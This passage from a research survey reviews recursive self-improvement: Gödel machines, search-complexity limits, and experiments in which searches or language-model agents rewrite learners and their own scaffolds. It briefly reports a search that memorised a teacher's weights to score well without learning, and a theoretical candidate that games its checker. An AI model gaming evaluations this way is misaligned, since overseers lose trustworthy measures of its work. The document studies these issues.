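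OOPS keeps its basic search procedure fixed. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that could rewrite that as well. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. It rewrites part of itself only after proving that making the change now is better for the goal than continuing to look for other changes. Because the proof compares the change with everything the machine might find later, the machine cannot get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a bigger one. This holds only if the axioms are consistent and describe the real environment correctly.

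A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine will miss some useful changes even with unlimited computing. With realistic computing, it may never find its first proof, since it initially searches using a version of Levin search. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they cannot prove useful, because the changes do well in tests. This counts against Schmidhuber's reply that people cannot do much either when no proof exists that a change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that uses language models, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

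### When small steps are enough

Levin search is slow because a failed program provides no information about where a better one might be. As Ashby saw, selection can avoid this if the score shows when the searcher is getting closer. Suppose the target is a string of 100 binary digits and the searcher starts with a random string. Each trial is a copy of the current string in which every digit has a 1% chance of flipping, and the searcher keeps the copy unless it scores lower.

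If the score is the number of correct digits, the search takes about e × n × ln n trials, or 1,250 for n = 100. At that length, when i digits are still wrong, about i in every 272 copies correct one of them and change nothing else, so the average wait is about 272/i trials. These waits add up to roughly e × n × ln n. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) gives a more exact formula, which comes to 1,070. A searcher that flips exactly one digit each time needs only about 450 trials.

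If only the complete answer scores, the same searcher needs about 1.6 × 2ⁿ trials, according to results collected by Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*. At a million trials a second, the first search would finish in about a millisecond and the second would take 6 × 10¹⁶ years. Other ways of scoring give very different results again:

| How the score works | Approximate trials for 100 digits |
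|---|---|
| Every correct digit counts | 1,250 |
| Digits count only up to the first error | 8,600 |
| Every correct digit counts, but the last five must change together | 10¹⁰ |
| Only the complete answer counts | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| The score rises as the searcher moves away from the answer | 10²⁰⁰ |

A misleading score is far worse than no score, because it leads the searcher to the wrong answer, and the searcher then has to flip all 100 digits at once to reach the right one.

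Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, applied similar reasoning to the evolution of learners. Suppose a capable learner needs C bits of built-in structure and each improvement requires R new bits at once. Evolution then takes C/R stages of 2ᴿ trials each, and the tests take longer as the learner grows, so the total testing time is proportional to 2ᴿ × C²/R. Raj set R at 30 and C at 400 million bits, within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome. He set the test of the finished learner at 25 years, about the time a person takes to grow up and get an education. Evolving this learner would take 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of testing, or 170 million years with a billion learners tested at a time.

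In this formula, doubling C quadruples the work, while cutting R from 30 to 10 reduces it by a factor of about 350,000. So the amount of work depends mainly on how large a jump each improvement requires, which nobody has measured for learners. Raj concluded that no efficient universal learner exists and that AI systems will not rapidly build ever more powerful successors. But both conclusions rest on principles that he proposed as hypotheses and did not prove.

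Hall was more hopeful because evolution had gone beyond single-celled life. Each new structure gives evolution more combinations to search, so it should have stalled at that stage. Hall reasoned that something about the way genes build bodies must keep the search manageable, and that programmers could probably copy it once somebody understood it.

### No free lunch, and the usual reply

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning scores. For example, if three candidates each score either 0 or 1, there are eight possible sets of scores. In four of these eight cases, the first candidate tested scores 1, whichever candidate it is. In six cases, a method finds a 1 within two tests, and in seven cases, within three. No method can do better across the eight cases,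 because one candidate's score gives no information about the others.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples. If images are labelled with the ten digits, every learner gets 90% of new images wrong on average across all possible labellings, which is no better than guessing.

The usual reply is that the real world is nothing like a random choice among all possible worlds. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's assumption "misguided", and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem makes general learning impossible, a claim that also conflicts with people's ability to learn physics, cooking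 and chess with the same brain.

But a structured world may still be hard to search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a score which is zero everywhere except at one point is simple to describe, because the description only has to give that point's location. If the location is a string of 100 binary digits, the description takes little more than 100 bits, but any searcher still has to try half the possible strings on average. Search over learners needs a world in which slightly better learners are close to much better ones, and the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem does not establish that.

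Hall discussed a related objection, that a learner can learn quickly only by making strong assumptions about what it will find, which narrow what it can learn. He countered with the theory behind AIXI's predictions, under which a learner with unlimited computing can find any computable regularity. He saw no barrier to approximating such a learner more and more closely.

### What evolution can learn, and how fast it can invent

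In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities can evolve with a realistic number of individuals and generations. An organism in his model is a rule that turns conditions into responses, such as switching on a gene when certain chemicals are present. Its fitness depends on how often it agrees with an ideal rule. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants on a limited number of cases. A class of rules is evolvable if the number of generations needed to get close to the ideal grows only as a power of the number of conditions, rather than exponentially.

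If every combination of chemicals is equally common, selection can find some simple rules, such as those of the form "respond when A, B and D are all present". It cannot find a parity rule, such as "respond when an odd number of A, B and D are present". With 100 chemicals there are 2¹⁰⁰ parity rules, and every wrong one agrees with the right one exactly half the time. The wrong rules are therefore all equally fit, so differences in fitness can't guide selection towards the right one, just as when only the complete answer scores.

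Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) showed that evolution in Valiant's model can learn exactly the rules that a learner can find from how well candidate rules correlate with the right answer, without seeing individual cases. A learner that does see individual cases can work out a parity rule over 100 chemicals from little more than 100 examples, because each example gives an equation and the equations can be solved with ordinary algebra.

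That is a strong argument for evolving learners instead of finished skills. The outer loop receives only overall scores, but the inner loop can use every example, so a learner can acquire abilities that selection could not have reached directly. But selection still has to find the learner, and neither theorem shows that a powerful general learner is evolvable.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin looked at invention without a fixed target in *Proving Darwin* (2012). His model has a single organism, a program that calculates a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. There is always room for more ingenuity, because the largest number that an N-bit program can produce grows faster than any computable function of N. Each mutation is a randomly chosen program that rewrites the organism, and shorter programs are more likely to be chosen. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching the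 fitness of the best N-bit program. Exhaustive search takes about 2ᴺ mutations, a designer who always picks the best mutation needs about N, and cumulative evolution takes between N² and N³. For N = 100, that is about 10³⁰ mutations for exhaustive search, 100 for design, and 10,000 to a million for evolution.

Random mutation therefore comes surprisingly close to design in this model. But many mutant programs run forever, and Chaitin assumed an oracle that recognises them, which Turing proved no computer can do in general. Chaitin also counted only the mutations, not the time to run each organism. So his result shows that cumulative selection can keep producing inventions, but not how much computing that would take.

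### Claimed limits on self-improvement

Other theorems are meant to show that self-improvement must stop. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected arguments of this kind in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). They include physical limits on computers and the observation that a program cannot get better at a task it already does perfectly, such as playing checkers. How much the formal limits matter for a real system often depends on whether it receives information from outside.

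If a program repeatedly rewrites itself without any input, anyone who has the first version and knows the number of rewrites can reproduce the latest version by running the process again. The latest version therefore contains hardly more information than the first version plus that number, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this logarithmic limit to Matt Mahoney (2010). The proof does not apply once the program reads outside data, because each observation can add information. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports Hector Zenil's result that language models training on their own output can improve without limit only if they build symbolic models or keep receiving an outside signal.

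Even in a closed system, Mahoney's limit applies to information, not skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human Go player by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules, the training program and some random numbers determine everything it learned. But it could not have discovered the boiling point of a new chemical by playing against itself. A closed system can work out the consequences of what it already contains, but it needs outside data to learn other facts about the world.

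Whether a particular system is closed depends on its feedback. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) classify feedback by whether it comes from people, the environment or other AI models. Users and laboratory experiments bring in new facts. A model that grades its own successors adds little new information, so a loop that relies entirely on such grades comes closest to the closed system these theorems assume.

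*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no finite amount of self-revision lets a program compute something that was uncomputable for it at the start, even with a thousand levels of programs that improve other programs. A finite amount of outside data would not change that. But superintelligence probably does not require computing anything uncomputable. With enough memory, a 1980s home computer can compute every function that a modern data centre can, but the data centre is enormously faster.

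Outside data do not remove the limits on checking improvements either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can always decide correctly whether to accept a proposed change. A candidate could compute the checker's decision about it, then perform badly if the decision is "accept" and well if it is "reject". The checker would be wrong either way, and adding randomness does not solve the problem. But the same paper shows that a checker can succeed if the proposals come from a known, finite list and are judged by a test of limited length. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves the related result that an agent cannot certify its own ability on all the tasks it has not yet seen.

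These theorems rule out perfect checking, but self-improvement does not need it. Natural selection had no perfect checker and still produced people. Testing on a thousand new tasks is enough to estimate a success rate to within about three percentage points.

Physical limits apply however much data a system receives. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models improvement that depends on computing, data, energy and capital, so bounds on those resources also bound growth. But the physical limits are very high. Schmidhuber cites a limit of about 10⁵¹ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer, while OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, comes to about 3 × 10²¹.

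## Experiments that evolved learning methods from simple parts

Experiments can measure how large a jump each improvement requires, at least for small learners. Early results were poor. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed work in evolutionary computation and found that nobody had evolved a nontrivial program from scratch without human help.

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* concludes that software is hard to evolve because the space of working programs is "very large and discrete". Changing one instruction in a working program often breaks it completely. In passages that appear in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?*, Yampolskiy added that the field's "human-competitive" results were all just optimisations. He also estimated that reading out all the DNA in the biosphere amounts to about 10³⁹ operations a second, 10²² times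 the speed of the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. But most of that activity keeps cells running rather than finding better designs, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much computation a search would need.

### AutoML-Zero: starting with empty programs

Two years later, a team at Google tried to evolve complete learning programs out of basic mathematics. In *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), each candidate program has three parts. *Setup* runs once and fills a small memory with starting values. *Predict* takes an example, such as an image, and outputs a guess. *Learn* then receives the right answer and can change anything in the memory. Each part is a list of instructions such as "multiply this number by that matrix and store the result here". The team allowed 65 operations, all of a kind that people usually learn by high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to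 machine learning.

The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each round, the computer picks ten programs at random, copies the best one, usually mutates the copy, and deletes the oldest program in the population. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, fills one of the three parts with random instructions, or changes a single constant or memory address. To score a program, the computer runs Predict and Learn on training examples, then runs Predict alone on new ones. The score is the program's median accuracy over several small tasks.

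To measure how rare working learners are, the team first made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the program's length in advance. The task was to learn a linear relationship between eight numbers and an answer. Only one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed learner. That is equivalent to guessing about 23 bits correctly at once, somewhat fewer than the 30 bits per improvement that Raj assumed. Evolution did only five times better than random search on this task, but its advantage grew on harder tasks, where working programs could be as rare as one in 10¹².

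Next, the team generated data with small "teacher" neural networks and let the search use the operations found in such networks. When the fitness measure covered a single teacher, the search wrote that teacher's weights into the program, which then scored well without learning anything. This kind of shortcut has also appeared in artificial-life programs. With 100 different teachers, no fixed set of weights could fit them all, and the search produced a 14-instruction program that learns its weights by backpropagation, though its rule for the second layer of weights is only approximate. This was an impressive rediscovery, but people had narrowed the search space to operations they already knew were useful.

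The main experiment removed those restrictions. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and ships, in tiny photographs that the team had compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The search ran on 10,000 processors. Such runs usually lasted five days, long enough to try roughly 10 to 40 trillion candidates at the reported speeds. In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program did better on new pairs of objects than a two-layer neural network designed by people. On full-size images, the best program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. The team had used as much computing to tune the network as to find and tune the program. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, kept its weight changes to a standard size and accumulated its weights over time. Researchers already knew versions of all four techniques.

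AutoML-Zero is the closest experiment here to the strict reading of the search proposal. It started from empty programs, used no human text, and found enough small improvements to reach a working learner. That weakens Yampolskiy's explanation, since this space of programs is also large and discrete. But the result, a small neural network that can tell cats from ships, is very far from general intelligence. The program format also makes further progress harder. It has no loops, so the search would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately, and it processes one example at a time, which rules out techniques that work on batches. People also had to clean up the results by hand, because a program might set its learning rate with an expression that happened to give a good value on the small tasks but failed on others.

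### Searching for one part of a learner

Other teams reduced the computation needed for the search by fixing most of the learner and varying one part. Co-Reyes and Miao (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a better *loss function*, the formula whose value training minimizes. They usually started from DQN, DeepMind's algorithm for learning Atari games. DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring, a quantity written Q. It then adjusts this estimate towards a target, which is the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next situation. This is *temporal-difference learning*, and DQN's loss is δ², where δ is the difference between the target and the original estimate.

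The search represented each formula as a graph of inputs and operations and mutated the better ones. Every candidate first had to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and the computer gave a score of zero to those that failed. With a population of about 300, good formulas appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days on ordinary processors. When the search began from random formulas, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning. When it began from DQN, it found an improvement called DQNReg:

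loss = δ² + 0.1 × Q

The extra term pushes the estimates down, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate future reward. The full paper, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), ranks the candidates and lists DQNReg with a score of 3.907 and the original δ² in 13,246th place with 2.28. DQNReg also beat three human-designed algorithms on all four Atari games that Co-Reyes and Miao reported, even though the search had used no games with images.

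Lion, another Google result, is an *optimizer*, a rule for turning measured errors into weight changes. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes the program search that found it. The search started from optimizers that people had written, restarted repeatedly, and tested the most promising candidates on larger tasks, a process that *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) calls funnel selection. A single run still evaluated 30,000 candidates, according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). Lion keeps a running average of the recent direction of change for each weight, discards its size, and moves every weight up or down by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than Adam, the standard optimizer, and Google has used it in its search advertising. Its gains are small or statistically insignificant in some settings. A separate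 evolutionary search, reported in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at this kind of update, although its designers knew about Lion and may have chosen the building blocks with it in mind.

VeLO is an optimizer that is a neural network instead of a formula. Its designers trained it with *evolution strategies*, a method that tries small random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that do better. This takes a great deal of computing. According to *Celo2* (2026), VeLO's training used runs of up to 200,000 learning steps on many tasks, and evolution strategies change the optimizer only once per run. The training method for Celo2, a successor, changes the optimizer every 50 steps. Celo2's training used only small networks that classify images, yet it also performed well on much larger tasks.

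### DiscoRL

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a learning rule discovered on toy tasks could make some progress on Atari games. But *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues) pointed out that searches with few built-in assumptions had still not beaten the best human designs. DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, beat those designs and is the strongest result so far.

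DiscoRL searches for a neural network, called the meta-network, that teaches other networks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. Many agents play different games. Each agent's network outputs the probability of each action, along with some extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and its rewards, and produces a target for each output.
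3. The agents adjust their weights to bring their outputs closer to the targets.
4. The system calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and changes it in the direction that would have raised them.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. The extra numbers let it develop predictions that no human designer had thought of. Some of the predictions it developed rise shortly before a large reward, and others carry information about how varied the agent's future actions will be.

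DeepMind discovered the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. The summary *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, as 13.86 on the usual Atari scale, where a human player scores 1. That beat every published rule designed by people. The search took about 600 million steps per game, as many as three ordinary training runs. Disco57 also worked on games it had never seen. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of randomly generated games, and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition for NetHack, a dungeon game known for its difficulty.

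For the second rule, Disco103, DeepMind added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the training games. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on everything else, and it reached human-level play in the survival game Crafter. So a wider range of training games produced a better learning rule. The search ran for 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. At a peak of about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second per core, it used at most 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Computing power therefore doesn't limit DiscoRL at present.

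In a commentary for *Nature*, Lehman (2025) argued that the main advance was the search space, which people had designed. It was wide enough to contain new learning rules and smooth enough to search, but a truly different idea of reinforcement learning would lie outside it, and a person would have to widen the space before the search could find that idea. DeepMind's researchers also designed the agents' networks, the form of the updates and the way the system improves the meta-network. Step 4 follows a gradient, so there is no population of competing rules. Lehman doubted that a single line of small improvements would lead to "boundless innovation".

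Two papers from November 2026 tested DiscoRL outside its original conditions. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced the human-designed training games with random ones. In each game, one random neural network determines how the situation changes after an action, and others help determine the reward. Gaspard kept 16 games in which DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of action, then ran DiscoRL's procedure on them with small agents for 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 evaluation games, including six designed by people, but DQN beat it on 25 of them. DeepMind's Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six human-designed games. The agents in these tests were far smaller than the ones DeepMind used and had much less time to learn, so this does not overturn the Atari result, but it shows that DiscoRL's advantage depends on the conditions.

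Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in teams where the partner was also learning. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, averaged 18.5 points with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the partner was responsible for the gain. When Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before training.

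### Tuning or design?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that outer loops are good for tuning learning algorithms but will not do most of the designing. An outer loop has to let each candidate learner learn in order to test it, which is slow, so it can run relatively few tests and contributes relatively little information. That is enough to choose good settings within a family of algorithms that people designed, but Byrnes did not think it was enough to invent a complex learner whose workings nobody understands. He noted that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm directly.

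The writer Gwern objected that Byrnes had ignored the best counterexamples, including AutoML-Zero, evolved optimizers, and the evolving populations of agents that DeepMind used to train its StarCraft program. Gwern also asked why the work of Co-Reyes and colleagues did not count, since their search had found temporal-difference learning by itself. Byrnes replied that the search found it only because the researchers had made sure the search space included that algorithm. By his count, the winning formula contained at most 104 bits of information, and using it required thousands of lines of human-written code.

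| Result | What the search chose | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | The whole program, including how it learns | The operations, the cycle of training and testing, the labelled images |
| DQNReg | One formula | The network, its memory of past play, the training method |
| Lion | One update rule | The optimizers it started from, the networks, backpropagation |
| DiscoRL | The weights of the meta-network | The networks' design, the form of the updates, the games |

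Byrnes was right about DQNReg, and Lion also fits his argument. By Ashby's measure, picking one candidate out of 30,000 is a 15-bit choice. Repeated selection can add up to more, but Lion is still a short formula. AutoML-Zero is a better counterexample to his argument because its search designed the whole learner, although a very simple one.

DiscoRL is the hardest case for Byrnes. Its outer loop set every weight in the meta-network, starting from random values, because a gradient shows how to change each weight, whereas a fitness score is only one number per test. Byrnes's claim that an outer loop can contribute little information therefore applies to searches that rely on scores alone, such as the evolutionary searches in the strict reading. Researchers also cannot fully explain what the meta-network's predictions represent, so the search produced a learning rule that nobody fully understands.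 Byrnes's other claim, that people do most of the design, still holds for DiscoRL.

Another objection in the same discussion concerned GPT-3, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Training produced this ability without anyone programming it. Byrnes did not think this kind of learning could amount to general intelligence unless the model could also keep updating itself. The ability also came from training on human text, so it supports only the broad reading. One participant agreed that progress on outer loops had been weak, but thought this was a reason to raise the estimated computation required from about 10²⁸ operations to 10³³, not to rule the approach out. The higher figure is two million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

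### Clune's three pillars

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) sets out the most ambitious plan for automating all of this. In it, the computer scientist Jeff Clune contrasted two routes to general AI. In the manual route, people discover dozens or hundreds of components and then work out how to combine them. In the other, an *AI-generating algorithm* learns as much of the design as possible. Clune preferred the second route mainly because learned systems had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as in computer vision after 2012, and because, like Chalmers, he saw natural evolution's success as evidence for it. He thought this route was more likely to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

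An AI-generating algorithm would need three "pillars": searching for network architectures, searching for learning rules, and generating environments to learn in. When Clune wrote, architecture search had already produced the network that held the record on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition. But people designed the transformer, the most important architecture of the period and the basis of today's language models. The search for learning rules has progressed the most since Clune's paper, mainly because of DiscoRL.

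Clune expected generating environments to be the hardest of the three, and it is still the least developed. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a trend towards it. GREMLIN's random games are a small example, but Gaspard could not tell whether they cover a wide enough range of problems. *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates tasks for systems that discover algorithms, in fields from language modelling to predicting greenhouse gases. But the team wrote the code for each field by hand, so the generator can vary the problems but cannot add new kinds. Natural evolution did not have this limit, since each new species changed the environment for the others.

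### When a language model proposes the changes

All the searches described so far made changes at random or by following a gradient. A language model can instead read a program and its test results, guess what is wrong, and rewrite the code, as AlphaEvolve and several self-rewriting agents do. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model varies the learning rule while the network, optimizer and training loop stay fixed. Using a language model this way means that the improver is no longer simple and that it brings human knowledge into the search.

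Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, went further and let the system edit its own instructions. One language-model agent, the task agent, rewrote a program that searches for the lowest point of an unknown function by trying different inputs. The program began as a small neural network that adjusted two settings of a standard search method. A second agent, the hyper agent, rewrote the task agent's instructions and its own. Fitness ran from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the program found the true lowest point.

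After 100 steps, the best program averaged 0.967, compared with 0.883 for the starting program and 0.894 for the best earlier method. The new program thus removed about 70% of the earlier method's remaining error. This is a clearer measure than the 121.7% improvement Yu and colleagues report, which compares how far each of the two scored above the worst method in the comparison (0.834). The test functions were new to the neural network, but the outer loop seems to have used the same test set to choose between versions of the program. If so, the test was not held out from the whole search, and the score may be somewhat too high. Yu and colleagues also tried the program on other problems, including route planning for drones, and concluded that it does not overfit easily.

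The hyper agent did change how the system looks for improvements. When the task agent's early edits failed to help, the hyper agent banned minor changes and wrote rules for what counts as a new idea. But a single run with one large jump, from 0.918 to 0.971 at step 63, is too little evidence to tell whether these edits sped up later improvements. The most useful ideas were also already known. At step 4 the task agent produced a variant close to SHADE, an optimizer published in 2013, and before the jump at step 63 the hyper agent told it to borrow from other known methods. AutoML-Zero had to test trillions of candidates to find techniques that researchers already knew, while this system needed only 100, largely because its language model had learned about such techniques from human text.

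## Experiments in which language models rewrite their own agents

Language models can also propose changes to the programs that run them. A run usually tries only about a hundred candidates, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

In these experiments, an *agent* is a language model plus the ordinary code around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold contains the model's instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to try again. Usually only the scaffold changes and the model's weights stay fixed, because rewriting code is much cheaper than training a new model.

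In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier self-modifying programs had to search through low-level instructions or raw network weights, and argue that natural language greatly reduces the number of changes worth considering. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules. Language models now do part of this work using what they learned from human text and code, so these experiments are mainly relevant to the broad reading of the search proposal.

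### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed with tests. They started with one simple coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then produced 80 new agents, one per generation. A generation works like this:

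1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children already makes it less likely.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, including the official tests, which the parent could not see during the attempt. A fixed prompt asks the model for one improvement that would help with coding in general.
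3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming request and carries it out on its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

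The last rule matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. Twice in the main run, an ancestor of the best final agent scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had learned to view files by line and to replace short passages instead of whole files. It had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. These changes are sensible but would not surprise an experienced programmer.

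The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that also guided the search, so it is not a held-out result. Polyglot gives a better idea of the real gain. The score there rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used in the search, but by only 16.5 points, about a third less, on the full benchmark. The evolved scaffold also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks with it and 19.0% with the original scaffold.

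Zhang and Hu's team also ran two comparisons, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later improvements harder. The results suggest that better agents made better changes, which is plausible because editing an agent is a coding task. But the full system and the comparison runs were soon working on different agents, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the skill of the agent making the changes.

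A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Later systems were designed to get more out of each generation. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), agents from different branches of the archive share their edits and records of their failures. With newer Claude models, this system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced about as many agents. The best human-designed system in the comparison scored 71.8%. Both evolving systems switched to a stronger Claude model for the last third of the run, so their total gains do not measure the effect of evolution alone.

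The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead picks parents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent that scores well may have poor descendants, and the reverse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a later comparison by the makers of a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark not used in the search, the scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved lost 3.4 points, while the rival's gained 10.0. Choosing parents by their descendants does not help if the descendants' scores reflect skill at a narrow set of tasks.

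### AlphaEvolve and the longer loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to improve other programs, but it does not change its own code. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evolving programs against a fixed evaluator to improve algorithms and hardware designs.

AlphaEvolve can still contribute indirectly to its own improvement. Google has used some of the algorithms that AlphaEvolve found to train the language model it runs on. Faster algorithms shorten the training of the next model, and a better model may propose better algorithms. AlphaEvolve benefits in this way only when people train a new model, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can use an improved agent in the next generation. The gain also depends on how much of the training time the new algorithm affects. If it doubles the speed of a step that takes 10% of the time, the whole run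 becomes only 5% shorter.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent but not the prompt in step 2, which tells the model how to look for improvements. That prompt is about coding. If the task were reviewing scientific papers, a better reviewer would not necessarily be better at editing software. As Liu and colleagues put it in their survey, improving an agent's abilities does not necessarily improve its ability to produce further improvements.

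*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026) made the improver editable too. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both systems. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent starts with little more than the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase", and it can rewrite that instruction and the rest of its code. It cannot change the language models, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

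The main experiment gave each system two jobs at once. The first was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. The second was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, while in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Each method ran five times for 100 generations, with these median scores on the held-out tasks:

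| Method | Paper review | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the fixed improver usually failed to correct this in 100 generations. Failing to correct the format is a weakness in an improver, but a much smaller one than being unable to judge papers. The robot results are easier to interpret. A reward for height alone produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, whereas hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump.

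The difference between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either job. On Polyglot, Hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the older system's. So an editable improver did not clearly beat a good human-written one, but people no longer had to write a new improver for each field.

The edited improvers kept records of every generation's scores and notes on what had worked. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer so far, at 63%, but too harsh. A later change meant to correct this went too far, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. Unlike random mutation, the meta agent could learn from this mistake. It traced the problem to phrases such as "critical yet fair" and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection.

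#### Moving the improver to a new field

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvers had learned anything general by giving them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 generations to produce a better grader and could not edit itself during the test. The original improver had a median gain of 0.0, while hyperagents taken from the paper and robot runs gained 0.630.

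This comparison moved the whole hyperagent, so the old task agent might have been responsible for the gain. A further experiment moved the two parts separately:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
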